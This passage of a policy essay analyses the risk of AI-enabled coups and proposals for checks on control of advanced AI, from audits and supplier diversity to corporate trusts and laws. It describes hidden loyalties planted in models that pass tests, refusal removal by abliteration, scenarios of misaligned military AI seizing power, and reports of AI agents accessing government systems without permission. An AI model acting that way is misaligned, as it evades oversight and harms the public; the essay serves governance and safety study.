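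Unlike all of these people, a ruler with a complete AI workforce would not need anyone, and that could matter a great deal. Holding office made Zambian politicians more inclined to return favours, plausibly because they could get little done without other people. Magee and Smith think the powerful feel distant from others because they depend on them less, so their theory seems to predict an extreme effect in someone who depended on nobody. But that prediction goes far beyond the evidence for the theory. When Giurge and her colleagues repeated the Swiss game, giving leaders three followers instead of one made no clear difference to how much they took, and it would be rash to extrapolate from such results to a hundred million followers.

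### Reasons for doubt

Governments can stop AI companies. A state has courts, police and an army, and the companies have offices and data centres on its territory. Whether a government will use these means is less certain. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that the heads of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it too. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and doesn't assign any public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Görgen adds that OpenAI had just confirmed that its AI agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the stock market regulator earlier in the year.

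A government that took over a company to stop its chief executive would also acquire the company's AI. This might only replace one danger with a larger one, since nonplus already thinks heads of government are involved in most of the risk.

Competition between companies offers a different kind of protection. Forethought accepts that if everyone had the most powerful AI, groups could keep one another in check and a small group would find it hard to take over a country. According to Cotra, the leading companies were still close together as of June 2026. That may not last, because rising training costs mean fewer organisations can afford to build the largest models, and because a government might merge the leading projects for security. Competition also does little to restrain a head of government who can insist that every supplier's systems obey him.

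Armies and ministries may be slow to hand their work to AI. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious, but it also expects competition between states to push them into using autonomous weapons, perhaps in a hurry during a crisis. A coup would not require automating the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Delay would still be valuable, because soldiers and officials can refuse orders for as long as they are human, and legislators would have time to decide whom AI systems should obey. Delay would help less against the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it could happen through a long series of small replacements that each look sensible.

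AI systems could also refuse to help people seize power illegitimately. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that such people have always needed "many hands". It asks Claude to think of itself as one of those hands and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the *California Law Review*'s website, compares this with the conscientious objection that society allows soldiers, doctors and pharmacists. The comparison is imperfect because a commander does not write a soldier's conscience and cannot revise it, whereas a company can train and retrain its model. An AI that refuses illegal orders is therefore a useful check on its users but a much weaker one on whoever trains it. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, warn that calling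 such a document a constitution can obscure who holds the power to shape the AI's behaviour.

Citizens could also gain from AI. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that voters could use AI agents to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. He also describes a darker possibility, resembling George Orwell's *1984*, in which the state uses technology to watch everyone. Easier fact-checking would help voters control their government, but much less so if the government no longer needed their votes.

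Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, may be a greater danger than any human ruler. Davidson considers AI-enabled coups "comparable in importance" to a takeover by AI itself, and much more neglected. He has also argued that rule by one person might be worse than an AI takeover. *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's forum post about her article, reports two objections to separating these dangers. The first is that in most scenarios both people and AI systems would be seeking power, so it would be hard to tell at the time which kind of takeover was happening. The second is that if either succeeded, humanity would lose most of the value of its future.

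The distinction still matters, because what reduces one danger can increase the other. A ruler who wants to do without people needs AI that reliably obeys him, and reliable obedience is close to what solving alignment would provide. If researchers do not solve it, he may take power with systems he does not control. Forethought thinks a coup of that kind could succeed for a while, until the AI systems seized power for themselves. Cotra imagines a similar case in which misaligned systems in the American and Chinese armies cooperate against both governments.

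She also sees a tradeoff in how many companies there should be. If several companies were at a similar level, it would be harder for any one to dominate, but a close race would leave each less time to make its systems safe. A single project with a long lead could take the time to be careful, but its leaders would have exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

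## Proposals for sharing control over advanced AI

Most proposals for preventing an AI-enabled coup would let someone outside the leader's circle see or stop what she does with the strongest AI systems. The most detailed proposals come from Forethought, which wants companies and governments to act before AI can replace the staff who might refuse to help. The proposals differ a good deal in how easily the leader could remove whoever is checking her.

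### Rules, audits and access

One proposal is to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Forethought wants every company to forbid such help in the document, often called a model spec, that describes how its models should behave. Systems that do AI research should also refuse to plant a hidden loyalty in their successors or bypass the company's security. For armies, Forethought suggests a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

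Here the model itself is the check, and it could stop a general or minister who merely uses the system. It would struggle with a plot split into small requests, because each can look legitimate on its own. Lobbying is legal, for example, and people look for weaknesses in a ministry's computers in order to fix them. A model that sees one conversation at a time may not notice that the requests are connected, so Forethought wants companies to log use and review it over many sessions. It also wants several independent groups to test whether each model can be tricked into helping. These safeguards would not restrain the people who train the model.

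Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat the most advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside the people, the state and companies, with checks between all four. They mean this as a description of the systems' effects and do not claim that AI is a person. But a system that obeys its maker is hardly a separate centre of power. Counting it as one could make control look divided when a company holds two of the four centres.

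Audits for hidden loyalties look for goals that the people training a model may have secretly planted in it. A model with a concealed goal may behave perfectly in tests, so Forethought wants auditors to examine its inner workings and training data, and ideally the training code with its full history of changes. Companies could also calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the billions of numbers that make up the finished model, and store copies of the code in several places. If anyone altered the model later, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies. A fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty planted during training, which is one reason to have different teams control different stages of the work and several people review the code.

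An outside auditor could expose a compromised model before an army bought it, but only if the company gave her access. If the company refuses full access, Forethought's fallback is an internal team that sees everything and outsiders who see less. That leaves part of the check to people the chief executive can dismiss. The auditor also needs somebody to act on her findings. In the Indonesian villages Olken studied, much of the theft continued even when an audit was certain.

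Forethought also proposes giving several outside parties access to AI's strongest abilities, with the choice of parties depending on the ability. Hacking skills should go first to the people who defend critical systems, and AI research skills to employees and auditors, who could use them to find hidden loyalties in AI systems. Strategic advice should usually be available to everyone. If that is too risky, legislators from every party should still have it, because an opposition whose adviser is as good as the government's is more likely to anticipate a manoeuvre. Military abilities should stay in few hands, with several public bodies overseeing them.

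Permission to use a system is not enough to test it independently. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that researchers without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their best models. If they borrow computers from those companies, they depend on the firms they are supposed to test.

### Suppliers, data and open models

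Governments could buy their AI from several companies. Suppose each company has a 5% chance of having planted a hidden loyalty in its systems. If one company supplies an army, there is a 5% chance that all the army's systems are compromised. With three independent suppliers, each providing a third of the systems, that chance falls to one in 8,000, but the chance that at least a third are compromised rises to about 14%. Since a coup may need only a few battalions, three suppliers are safer only if the uncompromised systems would detect and resist the others. Forethought suggests having different companies' systems monitor one another.

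The suppliers may also be less independent than they look. Marciniak points out that competing models can depend on the same cloud provider or chipmaker. A ministry with contracts for three models could still lose access to all of them if one data-centre company cut it off.

Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose a check at an earlier stage, when AI companies acquire data. The companies need new journalism, research and user records, but a journalist who bargains alone has little leverage because information costs almost nothing to copy. If many producers pooled their rights in one organisation, it could demand payment, as well as reports on how a company uses the data or limits on what its models may do. Neither a chief executive nor a president would appoint the people exercising this check.

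A company could respond by buying data from people outside the group, or by training on data it has already copied. Joint bargaining may also break competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to clarify or widen what the law allows. Even if governments do, withholding data works slowly. It might change who profits from the next model, but it would not stop someone who already has a system capable of seizing power.

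The most radical way to end exclusive access is to irreversibly publish a model's weights, the numbers set by training, so that anyone can run it. Vincent and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the best closed models may stay ahead and because using a large model takes capital. Publishing the weights also weakens another check, the model's tendency to refuse requests, which people can strip out with a technique called abliteration. If an open model is trained never to help with a coup, a version that will help may soon exist.

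### Checks inside the companies

Some heads of AI companies have worried about one person controlling the technology. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI partly because he feared that Google would dominate AI. In 2017 two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power. Founders with such worries do not always share control. Musk, for example, would keep most of the votes in SpaceX.

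Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2023 that nobody should trust one person with advanced AI, and that it was important that the board could fire him. OpenAI was then a charity that controlled a commercial subsidiary, and its directors had a duty to the charity's mission, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave the public few details.

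The dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A law firm's review later concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that his conduct had not required them to remove him.

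The board that dismissed Altman was a good one by Madison's standard, since most of its members did not depend on him for their posts or their pay. But it could not enforce the dismissal, because the staff and the investors could take the business elsewhere. Employees' refusal to cooperate is supposed to restrain leaders, but here it protected a leader from the board that oversaw him. An AI workforce would remove that obstacle, but the outcome might then depend on who controlled the AI systems on the day of the dismissal.

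OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the shares in a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also obtained a condition that lets a safety committee of the Foundation halt the release of a model. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so in a dispute they would largely be overruling decisions they had helped make.

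Anthropic gave the power to check its leadership to five trustees who own none of the company. The arrangement is meant to insulate them from any financial interest in Anthropic, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. At first the trustees could choose only one of five directors. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for a first public sale of shares, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees could therefore install directors willing to dismiss Amodei, whereas nobody at Meta could install directors to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg without his own votes. The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain major decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

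The seven founders hold most of the remaining power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a single special share owned by their joint company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other directors. The founders keep that majority even if they give away nearly all their ordinary shares. It lapses only after the number of founders in the joint company has stayed below three for 90 days. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's.

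The Trust's weak point is that other people can change it. A critical forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders can alter the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that under the new structure the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Employees could plausibly do that, given what happened at OpenAI. Mowshowitz also considers the Trust a sound governance body but not an AI safety body. In October 2026 its members were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one seat was empty.

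Anthropic has also set limits on itself, and these have been easier to change. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures were not ready. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers did not, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. Mowshowitz likewise reads the share filing as an offer to slow down only if the industry does.

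The argument about the race is reasonable, because a pause by one of several close competitors may achieve little. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping has become expensive, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to rewrite the promise. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay shows that the company will sometimes accept a setback for safety without a rule requiring it. But he and his colleagues could have decided otherwise, and no outsider could have held them to the delay.

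### Promises and laws

A limit binds whoever sets it only if someone else can enforce it. The White House commitment of 29 September 2026, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, gives no public authority that power. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four steps. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive all the reports.

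The effect of that last step depends on who chooses the company's board. At Meta and SpaceX, the reports could go to directors who owe their seats to the man they are supposed to check. At Anthropic, a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses a majority of the board.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the AI developers' safety commitment as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked over legislation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signers left open the possibility of turning the steps into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the commitment a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The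 companies did agree to dates, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They are to hire their outside auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews.

An auditor whom the company hires and pays is still better than none, especially if the company would otherwise be trusted to report its own failures. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would define how companies report such incidents.

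The American government has begun to build its own oversight of AI, but mostly inside the executive branch. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head its AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the staff's independence. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting new models.

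This could restrain a chief executive but not a president, and heads of government account for most of the risk in nonplus's estimates. Forethought proposes sharing information about the models' abilities, use and safeguards with officials and with legislators from all major parties, so that no one branch of government could keep it to itself.

National leaders and company heads signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine national leaders, including those of France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google, Meta and SpaceX are not on the list. The developers committed to disclosing their models' abilities and known risks, and to being able to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential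 channels for whistleblowers. But the developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", without specifying who decides when that is the case.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company may still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law partly solves the problem of companies withdrawing their own promises, because a company can now be punished for breaking its framework and has to change it publicly. The penalty is tiny for a company like Anthropic, which by Mowshowitz's count has raised $141 billion.

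The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These duties mainly concern models put on the European market, so many of them may not apply to a model that never leaves the company.

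Some authors want the law to regulate AI before its release. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can limit the development of advanced AI, as well as its deployment, in ways that independent auditors can verify. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and proposes discussing whether the most dangerous abilities should be off limits altogether.

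### The case for fewer hands

The main objection to sharing control is that each additional holder of a dangerous ability might misuse it. Suppose one holder in a thousand would use an AI system to make a deadly pathogen. If ten vetted bodies have the system, the chance that at least one makes a pathogen is about 1%. If a thousand people have it, the chance is 63%. This is the problem of independent action again, in which the person most willing to act decides for everybody. Sharing can also speed up the race between developers.

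Some people therefore prefer a single public project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AI as capable as humans, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Forethought accepts that centralising the work could reduce racing, pay for more safety research and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. But it argues that a single project with a long lead would know more about hiding loyalties in AI systems than any auditor would know about finding them. Without rivals, the project would also have less reason to share its best systems, and the army would have no second supplier to compare them with.

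If a government centralises AI development anyway, Forethought wants legislative committees and courts, and ideally allied countries, to oversee the project. It also wants several companies to sell access to what the project builds, and limits on what any one official can decide alone. These conditions would make a public project safer than a private monopoly, but a president who had just created the project would be well placed to weaken them.

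Control over an AI system can be shared without letting everyone use it, because permission to see the system, to block its use and to use it can be granted separately. A laboratory with a model that designs pathogens could withhold it from the public, require several people to approve any use of a version without safeguards, and let outside auditors read the logs. Legislators would know that the model existed but could not run it. Any one of these people could raise the alarm, but none could use the model alone, so it would have neither the thousand holders in the example nor a single one.

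Such arrangements slow people down, and Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. It still expects some to last, because a company cannot cancel government oversight by itself, and because removing a well-established safeguard is hard to do without a good reason. It also argues that even powerful people should want these protections while they do not know who will win. That argument is strongest when the competitors are evenly matched. A leader who already expects to win has much less reason to accept it, so agreement will probably be easier to reach early.

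The dispute became more pressing in November 2026, when Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Holding a model back keeps it from criminals and hostile states, but as long as the model stays internal, it also creates the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

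Rules that take effect at release, such as the pre-release testing Microsoft proposes, would miss a model that its maker uses only internally. Legal limits on development would cover it. California's law partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Forethought wants outsiders to know what internal models can do, especially models that carry out AI research. But a company's own summary includes only what the company has noticed and chosen to report. An inspector with access to the model could check the summary, and a regulator with the power to halt the model's use could act on the inspector's findings.
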